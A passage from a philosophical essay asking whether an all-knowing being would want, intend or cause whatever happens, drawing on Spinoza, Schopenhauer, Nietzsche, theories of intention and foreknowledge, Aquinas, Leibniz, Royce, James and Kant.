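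If so, the being at the bedside would neither object to the child's death nor approve of it as good. The Stoic sage, by contrast, believes that the death serves the good of the whole. The being's neutrality is also hard to reconcile with its knowing everything. Spinoza defined evil as what we certainly know to hinder us from attaining some good, and he said that the same music can be good for one person and bad for another. An all-knowing being would surely know that the fever was bad for the child in this sense. Spinoza could say that it knows this without being sad about it. But then it has some conception of evil, and he has to explain why it would be content while knowing that something is bad for the child.

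### A God without a will

God is the obvious example of a perfect knower, but Spinoza denied that God has a will in the ordinary sense. He wrote that any will we attributed to God would have no more in common with ours than the constellation called the Dog has with a barking dog. He held that will is one of the things God produces, related to God's nature as motion and rest are. Leibniz rejected this view and held that God chose this world from among many others.

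Spinoza's God can't be an example of a being that wants what happens because it knows everything. This God wishes for nothing, because wishing implies a lack, and has no intentions, if an intention requires a goal. Strictly speaking, God loves and hates no one, because love and hate involve joy and sadness, which are changes to greater or lesser perfection, and God can't change in either way. God never wants anything that fails to happen, but the same is true of anything that has no wants.

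Near the end of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that God loves himself with an infinite intellectual love, and he suggests that blessedness may consist in having perfection rather than in gaining it. Since Spinoza identifies God with Nature, this love would seem to include everything that happens. It is the nearest thing in the book to an all-knowing being's acceptance of events, but it is unclear what acceptance could mean for a being with no preferences.

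The claim about desire therefore applies to human beings, who agree with nature to the extent that they understand it and never understand all of it. We can't conclude from it that a mind that knew everything would want everything that happened, because on Spinoza's view such a mind might not want anything.

### From "it must happen" to "I want it"

Suppose a father has been lying awake thinking that he should have called the doctor a day earlier, and then learns that no treatment could have saved his daughter. He can stop regretting the delay, because his regret depended on the false belief that an earlier call would have saved her. His wish that she had lived never depended on that belief, so it can remain.

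The examples in Part Five do not show that such wishes disappear. Spinoza says only that seeing a loss as unavoidable "mitigates" the pain, and a milder grief may still include the wish. The example of the baby seems to depend on the fact that every baby is helpless and most grow out of it, rather than on necessity. On Spinoza's view, a fatal childhood disease is just as necessary as infancy, but it is rare and the child does not recover. We pity her, and doctors who understand the disease thoroughly can pity her too. A defender could say that the doctors don't keep its necessity vividly in mind, but would then need some evidence, besides the baby, that doing so would end their pity.

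He has a better reply if the actual world is the only possible one. Wishing that the child had lived would then mean wishing for something impossible, like a round square. We can say the words, but perhaps nobody who fully understood them could want what they describe. On this view, the father still has his wish only because he imagines his daughter getting well without thinking through everything that would have had to be different.

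I doubt that understanding why something must happen stops one from wishing otherwise, because people seem able to wish for things they understand to be impossible. A mathematician who has spent twenty years on a conjecture may find a proof that it is false. She then knows that it could not have been true, and may understand why better than anyone, but she can still wish that it had been. An all-knowing being is in a similar position. To know that "the child recovers" is false, it has to understand what her recovery would be. It can therefore think of her recovery, and nothing in that thought prevents it from caring whether she recovers.

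Schopenhauer, who also denied that events could have gone differently, took the other side. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he wrote that nothing reconciles us to necessity so well as knowing it clearly. One of his examples was King David, who pleaded desperately with God while his son was ill but thought no more about it once the boy was dead. In the biblical story, however, David explains that he fasted and wept because God might still have let the child live, and that fasting can't bring the boy back now. He then says that he will go to his son, but his son will not return to him, which suggests that he has lost hope of changing the outcome but still wishes it were different.

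A Spinozist might argue that understanding brings pleasure, and that this pleasure replaces the wish that things had gone differently. Spinoza held that pain stops being pain insofar as we understand its causes. He also held that we delight in whatever we understand in the highest way, and that this delight comes with the idea of God as its cause. But we can enjoy understanding something without being glad that it happened. A pathologist may be delighted to identify a rare infection and still wish that the patient did not have it. Pereboom doubts that the pleasure is guaranteed, since a student could acquire the knowledge through "classroom coercion" and not enjoy it. He also doubts that the pleasure would lead to love. If we discovered that a lifeless machine had produced the universe, we might enjoy learning how it worked, but we would not love it.

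Pereboom is especially wary of applying this kind of therapy to the death of one's child, where he thinks people are likely to deceive themselves and fail to deal with their grief. So if a bereaved parent says that understanding has brought them peace, that is only weak evidence that they no longer wish their child had lived.

### Knowledge that quiets the will

Schopenhauer disagreed with Spinoza about where complete knowledge leads. He believed that the inner nature of everything is "will", a blind and endless striving that people experience as their own wants. We suffer while we lack what we want, and when we get it we soon become bored or want something else. He thought someone who saw all this clearly could respond in either of two ways.

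Schopenhauer described two responses to knowing what life is. In the first, affirmation of the will, a person goes on wanting life, now deliberately rather than blindly. In the second, denial of the will, the same knowledge becomes a "quieter" of the will, and the person stops wanting things. His main examples of denial were saints and ascetics, who see that the separation between individuals is superficial and come to regard the suffering of every living thing as their own. They give up sex, property and comfort. He thought most people who reach this state get there through terrible suffering of their own rather than insight into the suffering of others.

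Schopenhauer distinguished denying the will from hating one's life. He argued that a person who commits suicide usually wants to live and rejects only the conditions of his life, so his act affirms the will. He also thought people cannot decide to deny the will. Denial happens suddenly, as if from outside, and he compared it to the Christian doctrine of grace.

If the same knowledge can lead to either result, knowledge alone does not determine what anyone wants. But Schopenhauer's text leaves some doubt about whether the knowledge is the same. He describes the person who affirms life as someone who would gladly live the same life over and over, and who has not yet recognized that constant suffering is essential to all life. He also says that denial comes from a changed way of knowing. Perhaps, then, he thought that anyone who understood completely would deny the will.

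Neither reading supports the conformity claim. If complete knowledge is compatible with both responses, it does not guarantee that the knower wants what happens. If it always leads to denial, the knower wants nothing, including what happens. One could object to the second reading that knowledge of suffering might just as well make someone want to relieve it as end all wanting. Schopenhauer thought that compassion comes from the same insight as asceticism, and a compassionate person still wants something.

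### Loving fate

Friedrich Nietzsche began as a follower of Schopenhauer and also admired Spinoza. In 1881 he wrote excitedly to his friend Franz Overbeck that he had found a predecessor in Spinoza, who also denied free will, purposes in nature and a moral order of the world. The following year, in *The Gay Science*, he named his own ideal *amor fati*, or love of fate. *Ecce Homo* later describes it as wanting nothing to be different, in the past, in the future or in all eternity. He wrote that one must not merely bear what is necessary, still less hide it from oneself, but love it.

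This is agreement with events in the fullest sense, since it means wanting them as well as accepting them. But Nietzsche introduced it as a New Year's resolution, not as something that follows from knowing that events are necessary. He said he wanted to learn more and more to see what is necessary in things as beautiful. He already believed that things were necessary, so that belief had not been enough to make him love them.

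Nietzsche's "seeing as beautiful" seems to differ from sour grapes, because he insisted on looking at what is terrible without disguising it. If beauty is not a matter of fact, a person could come to find an event beautiful without believing anything false about it, but knowing all the facts would not make him find it beautiful.

In another passage of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche imagines a demon who tells you that you will have to live your life again, exactly as it was, innumerable times. You might throw yourself down and curse him, or you might answer that you had never heard anything more divine. The news is the same in either case, and Nietzsche thought your answer would depend on how well disposed you were towards yourself and your life.

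## Can a being that knows its own future still decide anything?

People who hear the same news from Nietzsche's demon can want opposite things, but intention seems more closely tied to belief than desire is. Nobody can intend to catch a train she knows has left. This difference allows a short proof that an omniscient being's intentions always agree with what it does.

### Why its intentions never fail

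Many philosophers hold that whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." Anscombe observed that people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief. In Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya appear as philosophers who identify an intention with a belief about what one will do, and Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul as philosophers who deny that intending requires such a belief. Clark's own view is that intending entails the belief but is not the same thing. If he is right about the entailment, the proof needs only one more premise:

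1. Whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it.
2. Everything an omniscient being believes is true.
3. So an omniscient being does whatever it intends to do.

The proof doesn't imply that the being has any special power. If the being at the bedside is too weak to lift the child, it knows this, so it never intends to lift her. Similarly, a gambler who bets only on races whose results she already knows will never lose, even though her bets don't affect the races.

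Donald Davidson rejected the first premise. He imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies at once, but doubts that the tenth will be legible. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally, and he seems to have intended to make them without believing that he would. One reply is that he intends only to try, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* questions whether he would really have done what he intended if he tried and failed. Bratman's example of a forgetful man is harder to answer this way. The man intends to mail his bills on the way to work, but he knows he is too forgetful to count on doing it, so he doesn't believe that he will, and he may not even believe that he will try.

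The proof does not need the premise Davidson attacked, only the weaker condition that nobody intends to do something while believing that she will not do it. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates this. Someone offers you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it, so you can see that by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* discusses the puzzle and claims that a person convinced that she will not drink the toxin does not intend to drink it, although she might pretend to, even to herself.

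Suppose an omniscient being intended to do something but did not do it. It would have been true that the being would not do it. The being knows every truth, so it would have believed this, and by the weaker condition it could not have intended to do it. So an omniscient being does everything it intends to do.

Davidson's man can intend to make a tenth copy because he has no settled belief about whether he will succeed, but an omniscient being always has such a belief. The original proof relied on the being having no false beliefs, while this version relies on it knowing every truth. The difference matters if, as some philosophers of religion think, omniscience does not extend to future free acts. The being might then have no belief about whether it will do what it intends, and the weaker condition would not guarantee success.

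The result also depends on how strongly we state the condition. Mele's discussion includes the still weaker claim that a person who intends to do something is not convinced that she won't even try. This implies only that an omniscient being tries to do whatever it intends. Bratman treats consistency between intentions and beliefs as a requirement of rationality, which an irrational person might violate. If he is right, the proof applies only to a rational being, and the definition of omniscience does not mention rationality. Some of Bratman's critics think that even a rational person may intend each of two things she knows she can't both do, hoping to manage one. An omniscient being would have no reason to hedge like this, because it would know which attempt would succeed.

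### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies to intentions, not wishes. The being at the bedside still wants the child to live, and the proof doesn't show that this wish will disappear or come true.

The proof also doesn't show that the being intends everything that happens, or even everything it does. In a case based on one of Anscombe's, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realizes that the water is poisoned. He intends to pump the water and knows that this will poison the people inside, but he need not intend to poison them. Likewise, an omniscient being foresees every consequence of its acts, including those it would prefer to avoid.

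An omniscient being could know that it was going to do something without intending to do it. If it were going to mispronounce a word, it would know that, but the mistake would still be unintentional. If an intention is a kind of belief, though, it might seem that the being must intend all its acts, since it has a belief about each of them. Velleman proposed that intentions are expectations that bring about their own fulfillment, because we want to understand ourselves and so tend to do what we expect to do. Bratman objected that we would then be just as strongly moved to trip over a step once we expected to trip.

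### Is there anything left to decide?

The proof assumes that an omniscient being can have intentions, but several philosophers have argued that it can't. Deciding seems to require not yet knowing what one will do, so someone who already knows that she will order the soup seems to have no reason to study the menu. People rarely face this problem because they seldom know in advance what they will decide, but an omniscient being would always face it. In *Omniprescient Agency*, Hunt (1992) lists Richard Taylor (1964), Richard La Croix (1976) and Tomis Kapitan, in "Can God Make Up His Mind?" (1984), among those who have applied this reasoning to God.

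Giving up deliberation might not matter much. People deliberate because they are unsure what to do, and Descartes was content to say that an agent who always saw clearly what was true and good would not need to. Hunt thought that a more serious threat came from an argument by Kapitan that would rule out acting altogether. In simplified form, it runs:

1. To act, a being must at some time acquire an intention.
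2. It can acquire an intention to do something only if it regards doing it as still open.
3. It can regard something as still open only if it doesn't know whether it will do it.
4. An omniscient being always knows what it will do.
5. So an omniscient being never acts.

Hunt rejected the first step. A person who takes an umbrella when leaving the house does so intentionally because they take it out of a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry. If the handle catches in a coat pocket, or a hypnotist has planted the impulse, the person's reasons don't explain the behavior in this way. It doesn't matter when the person acquired the intention, so a being could have had all its intentions from eternity, provided that they depended on its reasons. Hunt borrowed a model of this from William Alston, who pointed to physical systems in which the value of one quantity at a given moment depends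 on the values of others at that moment.

Kapitan defended his argument in *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (1994). He held, as Hunt reports, that intending settles the mind, and that a mind can become settled only if it was previously unsettled. In *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (1996), Hunt replied that Kapitan had confused intending with deciding. He gave the example that he intends to phone his mother this evening but is not now deciding to, because he decided two hours ago. Kapitan also argued that intending to help a particular person requires information about that person, which one has to acquire. Hunt answered that to "acquire" something can simply mean to have it because of something else. Gold acquires its malleability from its atomic structure, but it never had that structure without being malleable.

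This reply seems right about intention, but it leaves little room for decision, because a being that has always had its intentions has never made up its mind. Alston accepted that an omniscient God could not really deliberate or form an intention. Such a being can still act for reasons, as a person does when they keep an old promise without reconsidering it.

The reply also doesn't help a being that becomes omniscient partway through its life, as Jains believe some people have. On the day it learned everything, it would learn about acts that it did not yet intend. Hunt's objection to the third step of Kapitan's argument is more useful. He used Alvin Goldman's story about a man who finds a book that correctly predicts everything he does. According to the last entry, he will kill himself in five years. The man comes to believe this, but his life is going well and he does not intend to kill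 himself. He will form the intention only later, if his circumstances worsen. So a person can believe that he will do something before he intends to do it, and the belief need not stop him from intending it later.

If someone will do a thing, it follows that she will not refrain, but not that she cannot. Hunt argued that missing this distinction can make knowledge of one's own future seem to close off the alternatives. He found the same mistake in the idle argument, citing a version about taking precautions during the bombing of London in 1940. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a man named John who shaved one morning. It was true that he would shave, and nobody can turn a truth into a falsehood. But he may still have had the power not to shave. If he had not shaved, the statement that he would shave would have been false all along.

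Kapitan gave a better example, a man called Nathan who could drink whiskey but has ruled it out on moral grounds. Nathan doesn't think he is unable to drink it, but whether to drink it is no longer an open question for him. Hunt replied that Nathan has closed the question only for planning and can always reopen it. That is true of Nathan, who doesn't know whether he will change his mind. But an omniscient being knows whether it will reopen the question and what it will do if it does. It may have the power to act differently, but it never wonders how it will act.

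Kapitan's later argument also relies on the fact that no one can now control what God believed in the past about his own future acts. If those beliefs can't be mistaken, the acts may seem beyond God's control too. Hunt observed that this makes the case against divine action depend on the much older dispute about foreknowledge and free will, which philosophers have not settled.

Perhaps an omniscient being could deliberate if it did not have its whole future in mind at once. A sleeping person still knows that the earth is round, in the sense that she would think so if she considered the matter. Hunt's *Does Theological Fatalism Rest on an Equivocation?* (1995) suggests that God might know the future in this way, by being able to form the right belief about any question he considered. Such a being could weigh its reasons before considering what it will do.

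Even if a being that knows its own future is free to decide, its foreknowledge may not help it decide well. Hasker has argued that a God who simply sees the future can govern the world no better than one who does not, because a complete view of the future already includes whatever God does in response to it. Hunt disagrees, and defended the usefulness of foreknowledge in *Prescience and providence* (1993). The dispute matters for the control claim, on which knowledge makes events follow the will. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know what would happen if she gave each drug. If she knows only that she will give penicillin and that the patient will recover, she cannot tell whether penicillin is the better choice.

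### The being that defies its own forecast

Suppose that an omniscient being comes to a fork in the road, and that it always does the opposite of what it foresees itself doing. If it foresees itself turning left, it turns right, and if it foresees itself turning right, it turns left. Its forecast is false either way, but an omniscient being's forecast must be true. So an omniscient being cannot always do the opposite of what it foresees.

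Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Donald MacKay used the idea implicitly from 1960, and Michael Scriven set it out more explicitly in 1965. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a version in which a predictor writes down 0 or 1 to say how someone will vote in a referendum, and the voter finds out and does the opposite. The prediction fails even though Rummens and Cuypers assume that earlier states of the world and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, and that the predictor has unlimited information and computing power.

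Scriven concluded that there is something essentially unpredictable about human behavior. Rummens and Cuypers disagree, since anyone could program a simple computer to answer 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1. They also deny that a vote cast by this rule is undetermined. Suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then the voter will choose 1, and even the predictor can work this out. But writing 1 would also make the prediction wrong, because the voter would then choose 0. An observer outside the universe can predict the vote correctly, because the voter never learns the prediction.

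MacKay used the paradox to defend free will. He held that a prediction of someone's choice counts as true only if it would still be true if that person came to believe it. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because what someone does may well depend on what they have been told. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael asks the reader to imagine adopting a policy of defying every prediction, and expects most people to think they could carry it out. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues, by contrast, that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Whatever the paradox implies about determinism, a being that always defies its own forecasts can't know what it is about to do.

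Omniscience can't get around this difficulty, because a being that forecasts its own acts already has the forecast, while the voter might never see the prediction. It would not help if the being knew its next turn without thinking about it, as a sleeper knows the earth is round. That kind of knowledge requires being able to form a true belief when considering the question, and a contrary being would falsify whatever belief it formed. Its knowledge could be safe if its acts never depended on that knowledge, as with the observer outside the universe, but then the being could not use the knowledge to decide anything.

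### Which wills can know what they will do?

The paradox shows that an omniscient being can't also be contrary in this way, not that omniscience is impossible. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the contrary voter with one who always does what the prediction says, so that either prediction would come true. An omniscient being with such a will would turn whichever way it believed it would turn. The forecast would then give it no reason to turn left rather than right, and something else would have to explain which forecast it had.

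An ordinary, steady will fits better with foreknowledge. Suppose the child's house is on the left, and the being cares more about reaching her than about surprising itself. It would turn left whichever way it expected to turn, so only the forecast that it will turn left can be true, and the being's reasons explain why. It can foresee the turn because it would still turn left after foreseeing it.

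Rummens and Cuypers think that most people fall somewhere between the contrary voter and the compliant one. Someone may accept the prediction that she will help her neighbor mend a shed, but defy a prediction if she discovers that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. So a person could read a true book of her own life only if, at every point, she would still do what it said after reading it. They think such a book is possible but a "quirky exception". This limits what Goldman's story can show, because the man who read about his own death must have been someone who would not defy the book, and many people would defy it.

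An omniscient being must therefore have a will that its own foreknowledge does not overturn. Its will agrees with events in the weak sense that it produces the acts the being foresees, but the being need not approve of those acts. It might know that it will lose its temper with the doctor tomorrow, wish that it would not, and lose its temper anyway, just as people can predict their own bad habits and still give in to them.

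The agreement also extends only to the being's own acts. The fever will kill the child whatever the being intends, so foreseeing her death is quite unlike foreseeing its own turn in the road. This would be different if the being's knowledge caused what happens, as some theologians have said of God's knowledge.

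## If the all-knowing being made the world, does everything happen as it wills?

In *Whether the knowledge of God is the cause of things*, Thomas Aquinas compared God's knowledge of the world to a builder's knowledge of a house. A visitor learns about the house by looking at it, but the builder knew what it would be like before it existed. Similarly, our knowledge comes from things, while God's knowledge causes them to exist. The visitor's knowledge is like the detective's list, and the builder's plan is like the shopper's, because if the house doesn't match the plan, the mistake is in the house. So if an all-knowing being made the world, events might agree with its will because they follow it.

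### Knowledge, will and power

Aquinas thought knowledge could not produce anything by itself, because the same knowledge can serve opposite purposes. A doctor who knows how to cure a patient also knows how to poison him, so something else has to explain which she does. In God's case, Aquinas said, the will explains it. He also held, in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, that God understands things that never have existed and never will. If a sick child died, God would understand her recovery as fully as her death, so if understanding were enough to make something happen, she would both recover and die.

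The early Christian theologian Origen seemed to reverse the builder's order when he wrote that God knows an event because it is going to happen. Aquinas accepted the inference that if something will happen, God knows it, but he denied that the event causes the knowledge. Mann's *Epistemology Supernaturalized*, a modern discussion of Aquinas's view, gives a reason for this denial. If God depends on nothing else, his knowledge of facts can't depend on those facts. But this assumes God's independence, which is not part of the definition of omniscience.

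Aquinas writes in *Summa Theologiae* that in human beings, knowledge directs an action, the will commands it, and power carries it out. He thought the three are one in God, but we can see what each contributes by imagining them separately.

Suppose the being at the bedside has no power. The child dies even though the being knows everything and wants her to live. Now suppose the being has the same wishes and unlimited power. It cures her, and its knowledge of her future is different only because her future is different.

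Knowledge still matters, since a powerful but ignorant being might cure the fever in a way that caused something worse. Aquinas could object that a powerless God is impossible, because God's knowledge and power are the same thing. But then events follow God's will because he is God, and we could not infer this from being told only that he knows everything.

### The judge and the murderer

Aquinas argued that whatever God wills must happen. An ordinary cause can fail because another cause interferes, as when a weak leg keeps someone from walking properly. But God is the universal cause, and every other cause depends on him, so nothing outside his control could interfere.

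The Bible says that God wants everyone to be saved, but Aquinas believed that some people are not. One way he reconciled the two was to distinguish antecedent will from consequent will. A just judge antecedently wills that everyone live, considering them simply as human beings, but consequently wills that a murderer hang, taking his crime into account. In the same way, Aquinas said, God antecedently wills that everyone be saved, but consequently wills that some be damned, as justice requires. What God wills consequently always happens, while what he wills antecedently may not.

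Antecedent will looks very much like a wish. Aquinas described it as a willingness rather than an absolute will, and he used the same Latin word for it as for "velleity", the incomplete willing of something impossible. So even on his view, God's wishes sometimes go unfulfilled. Unlike the being at the bedside, which can't save the child, the judge could spare the murderer but thinks he has a better reason not to.

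Aquinas also said that sinners who fall away from God's will fall back into it when he punishes them. In *De veritate*, he describes this as God's secondary intention and says that God's will "is still fulfilled in them", even though they don't obey it. This fulfillment is rather weak. A teacher who wants all her students to pass, but fails those who do badly, has carried out her grading policy in every case without getting what she wanted for the students who failed.

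Aquinas held that God wills natural evils and punishments by willing the goods they accompany, just as a lion kills a stag because it wants food, not because it wants the stag dead. The child's death from fever would be one of these natural evils, since God wills a natural order in which living things perish. But on his view God does not will sin in any way. Nor does God will that sin not be done, but he wills to permit it.

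Aquinas therefore did not believe that God's will and events agree completely. Whatever God wills by his consequent will happens, but sins also happen, and God does not will them.

He was also cautious about whether people should want what God wants. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, he imagines a judge who wants a thief executed and a wife who wants the thief, her husband, to live. Both may have good wills, because the judge is considering justice and the wife her family. We usually don't know what God wills in a particular case, so we need not want the same thing. But the blessed in heaven want exactly what God wants, because they see how everything they will relates to what he wills. This is close to the conformity claim, but the blessed already love God, so they are learning what someone they love wants.

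### The best possible world

In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz gave a fuller account of why God wills what he does. God could have made the world in many ways, and he chose the most perfect one, which is simplest in its laws and richest in what they produce. On this account, God knows what would happen under each option before he chooses, which is the knowledge the doctor choosing between drugs needed in the last section.

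Leibniz argued that to act less perfectly than one could is to act imperfectly. If we can show an architect how he could have made a better building, we have found a fault in his work, and a perfect being's work has no faults. Some of Leibniz's contemporaries replied that for any world, however good, there could be a better one. If they were right, God had no best world to choose. Leibniz called this an error, but he agreed that there is no greatest number, so he needs some reason to think that the goodness of worlds, unlike number, has a maximum.

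Leibniz also denied that God's choice makes the world good. If it did, he argued, God would deserve equal praise for doing the opposite, and justice would be whatever pleases the most powerful. In a passage from the preface to his *Theodicy*, reprinted in Dallas Baptist University's *Leibniz's Theodicy (1706)*, he says that a God who enjoyed others' misfortune would be no different from the evil god of the Manichaeans, who believed in one good god and one evil one. So a maker that always gets its way might still have terrible values. Leibniz thought God's will follows his knowledge of what is good, and Richard Swinburne has since argued that an omniscient and perfectly free being would have to be good.

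According to Leibniz, the more we learn about God's works, the more we will find them excellent and just what we might have wished for. He thus accepted a version of all three claims about knowledge and the will: events follow God's will, God wills what is best, and people come to want what happens as they understand it better. But the third claim depends on the first two, because if nobody had chosen the world for its goodness, learning more about it might just as well make us like it less.

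### Contentment and patience

In section 4 of the *Discourse*, Leibniz says that people who love God must be truly satisfied with everything that has happened to them through his will. They should be disposed to will what God wills even if they had the power to change it, rather than merely put up with it. This is acceptance in the sense used earlier, but Leibniz applied it only to the past. He thought it ridiculous to wait with folded arms for what God will do in the future. He held that we should act on what we presume God wants, which is for us to do as much good as we can.

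Parents whose child has a fever should therefore do everything they can to save her. If she dies, they should accept her death, but they need not conclude that God didn't want them to try. Leibniz says that God, as the best of masters, asks only for the right intention.

This advice assumes that the parents do not know the future. Chrysippus said he would move towards a sickness if he knew it was coming, which raises the question of what a father should do if he foresees that he will neglect his daughter. Leibniz answers this better than the Stoics. He held that God permits bad acts because he can bring a greater good out of them, but does not will them. So foreseeing his own neglect gives the father no reason to think God wants it.

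Leibniz thought Spinoza and the Stoics could teach only patience, the attitude of someone who stops swimming against a current because it is too strong. Forman explains in *Leibniz and the Stoics* that Leibniz wanted contentment, which requires believing that a wise master arranges events. Leibniz called this outlook *fatum Christianum*, or Christian fate. He criticized the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius for telling people to be content with events because they are necessary. What is bad for me, he wrote, does not stop being bad because it is good for my master, unless that good comes back to me. The Stoic comparison of a person to a foot faces this difficulty, since the foot gains nothing from being cut off.

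Forman thinks the older Stoics were closer to Leibniz than this suggests. Chrysippus held that even bedbugs are good for us, because they stop us from sleeping too long. Leibniz differs more sharply from Spinoza, whose God has no aims. But Leibniz was not always consistent. In an unpublished essay usually dated to 1695, he implied that thinking about the order of the universe is enough for contentment, without hope of justice in an afterlife.

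Leibniz's usual view requires more to be true of the world. If the child dies of her fever, nothing good that happens later in this life can benefit her. Her parents can be content on her behalf only if she somehow benefits after death. An all-knowing being would know whether she does. If she does not, it has grounds for patience but not contentment, by Leibniz's own standard.

### Does the maker will evil?

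The problem of evil is usually an objection to the existence of a good and all-powerful God, but it also bears on the claim that everything happens as God wills. Suppose someone tortures a prisoner. Either the maker of the world fully wills the torture, in which case its will includes an evil, or something happens that it does not fully will.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* describes several of Leibniz's attempts to reconcile God's will with the existence of evil. In a letter of 1671, he wrote that God wills Pilate's sin together with its punishment, because the two together are harmonious. He called this solution "harsh" and asked his correspondent not to share it. A year or two later, in the *Confessio philosophi*, he suggested that sins follow from God's understanding rather than his will, as the truths of mathematics do. On this view, God does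 not will evil, but only because much of what happens does not depend on his will. Leibniz eventually gave this up because it made everything necessary and left no room for freedom. In his mature work, he held that God wills the best whole and permits the evils it contains.

People who permit something bad can often say that they didn't know about it or couldn't stop it. An all-knowing and all-powerful maker has neither excuse. Leibniz stated the objection himself in an early work: someone who knowingly permits a sin, creates the opportunity for it and brings it about that the sinner wants to commit it should count as its author. Philosophers have offered several replies:

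- Some evils are necessary for greater goods, and any world without them would be worse. This was Leibniz's main reply.
- Free creatures can do wrong, and even an all-powerful being can't make them freely do right. Alvin Plantinga developed this reply in the twentieth century. It gives up some of the maker's control, because what happens then depends partly on what the creatures choose.
- Evil is only a lack of good, as darkness is a lack of light, so God does not create it. The young Leibniz thought this was like a violinist taking credit for two strokes of the bow but not for the discord they produce.
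- We know too little to judge. Leibniz compared critics of providence to people who hear a few beats of a song and condemn the whole melody.

The appeal to our ignorance can't help an all-knowing being, because it would know whether each evil has a justification. But knowing this wouldn't make any evil justified.

Suppose Leibniz is right and every evil belongs to the best possible world. The maker then accepts the torture, since it would not exchange this world for one without the torture. It need not intend the torture, just as the man pumping poisoned water need not intend to poison anyone. The maker may still wish that the prisoner did not suffer. Leibniz similarly used Aquinas's distinction to say that God antecedently wills the good of each person, but that not everyone's good can fit together in one world. So even the maker of the best possible world could have unfulfilled wishes.

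### Royce and James

Aquinas and Leibniz relied on God's power to bring events into agreement with his will. The American philosopher Josiah Royce tried to give knowledge a larger role. In *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885), he argued that an all-knowing mind must exist because people make mistakes. To be wrong about something, a person must be thinking of that very thing but fail to grasp it as it is. Royce thought this was possible only if some larger mind contained both the thought and the thing. Since we can be wrong about anything, he concluded that this mind, which he called the Absolute, must contain everything.

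In *The World and the Individual* (1899–1901), Royce argued that every idea expresses a purpose. Someone who hums the start of a tune is looking for the rest of it, and Royce held that anyone who thinks of an object is looking for it in a similar way. In his view, our purposes remain unfinished because we see only fragments of reality, while the Absolute sees all of it and so finds every purpose fulfilled.

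The purpose of an inquiry is different from the hope behind it, though. A father who asks whether his daughter will live wants to know the answer, and he also wants the answer to be yes. Learning that she died would answer his question without giving him what he hoped for. Likewise, having all the answers would satisfy an absolute knower's curiosity, but it would not fulfill a wish like the father's.

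Royce also argued that the Absolute shares our suffering, and that overcoming evil is part of a higher good, as overcoming fear is part of courage. This is a better reply, but it requires the whole to be good, not just known by the Absolute.

William James, Royce's friend and colleague at Harvard, thought this view failed to take evil seriously. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he contrasted Royce's claim that evil in time makes eternity perfect with a newspaper story about John Corcoran, a clerk who had lost his job through illness and could not find another. Corcoran's wife and six children had no food, and he killed himself. James thought people who live through such things know something about reality that philosophers like Royce had left out. Royce did not deny that Corcoran suffered, so the story doesn't refute him. But it is hard to say what higher good Corcoran's despair served, or why he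 should count his own purposes as fulfilled because the Absolute's are.

James had given a more precise argument in "The Dilemma of Determinism" (1884), a lecture in which he discusses a man who murdered his wife. We regret the murder, which means we think it should not have happened. If the world is a perfect whole and the murder is a necessary part of it, our regret is a mistake. But the regret is also a necessary part of the whole. So the world contains something that should not have happened, either the murder or the mistaken regret.

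A defender could say that the mistake is useful, because regretting murders makes us better people. James considered this reply and worried that it would make crimes seem useful too. An all-knowing being whose will agreed with events would, oddly, have to want the murder and also want everyone else to wish, mistakenly, that it had not happened.

### "Is" and "ought" for a perfect mind

In section 76 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant suggests that a perfect mind would not distinguish between what it ought to do and what it does. Moral laws appear to us as commands because we have inclinations as well as reason, and so sometimes fail to do what reason requires. A purely rational being, in a world that harmonized completely with the moral law, would do what the law requires. Similarly, Kant had said in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that no imperatives apply to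 God's will, or to any holy will. Telling such a being that it ought to keep its promises would be out of place, because it already wills to keep them.

Kant was talking about what a being with a holy will does, and its actions match the moral law because they follow it. He did not say that such a being would approve of everything that happens, such as a fever. Knowledge does not explain the match either. An omniscient being with a bad temper would know exactly what it ought to do and might still fail to do it. Kant's remark takes the moral law for granted, so it does not close the is-ought gap.

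The same section contains an idea that might help the conformity claim more. Kant thought we distinguish what is possible from what is actual because we need concepts to think of things and senses to find out which of them exist. A mind with an "intuitive" understanding would not need both, because it would grasp things directly, and it could think only of what exists. It could not wish that the child had lived, because it could not think of her recovery as something that might have happened.

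A mind that can't think of alternatives could not have chosen this world over others, as Leibniz's God did, or have understood things that never exist, as Aquinas's God does. Being unable to think of an alternative also doesn't amount to wanting what happens. A person who has never heard of any town but her own can't wish she lived elsewhere, but she may still dislike the town. Kant warned readers not to treat his examples as proved, and he did not claim to know that any such mind exists.

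### What a critic must deny

The case for saying that everything happens as the all-knowing maker wills can be put as follows:

1. An all-knowing being made the world, and nothing happens unless it causes or permits it.
2. Before making the world, it knew everything that would happen in it.
3. Anyone who makes something, knowing what will come of it and able to prevent it, wills whatever comes of it.
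4. So everything happens as that being wills.

A critic has to reject one of the premises. Atheists deny that a maker exists, and James preferred a God with limited power. Philosophers who exclude future free acts from omniscience can say that the maker took a risk without knowing how its creatures would behave. Aquinas and Leibniz would reject the third premise, because they thought God could permit a sin without willing it. A critic could also accept that premise if "willing" means intending or accepting, but deny it if "willing" means wishing. The judge knows that the murderer will die and could prevent it, but still wishes to some degree that the man could live.

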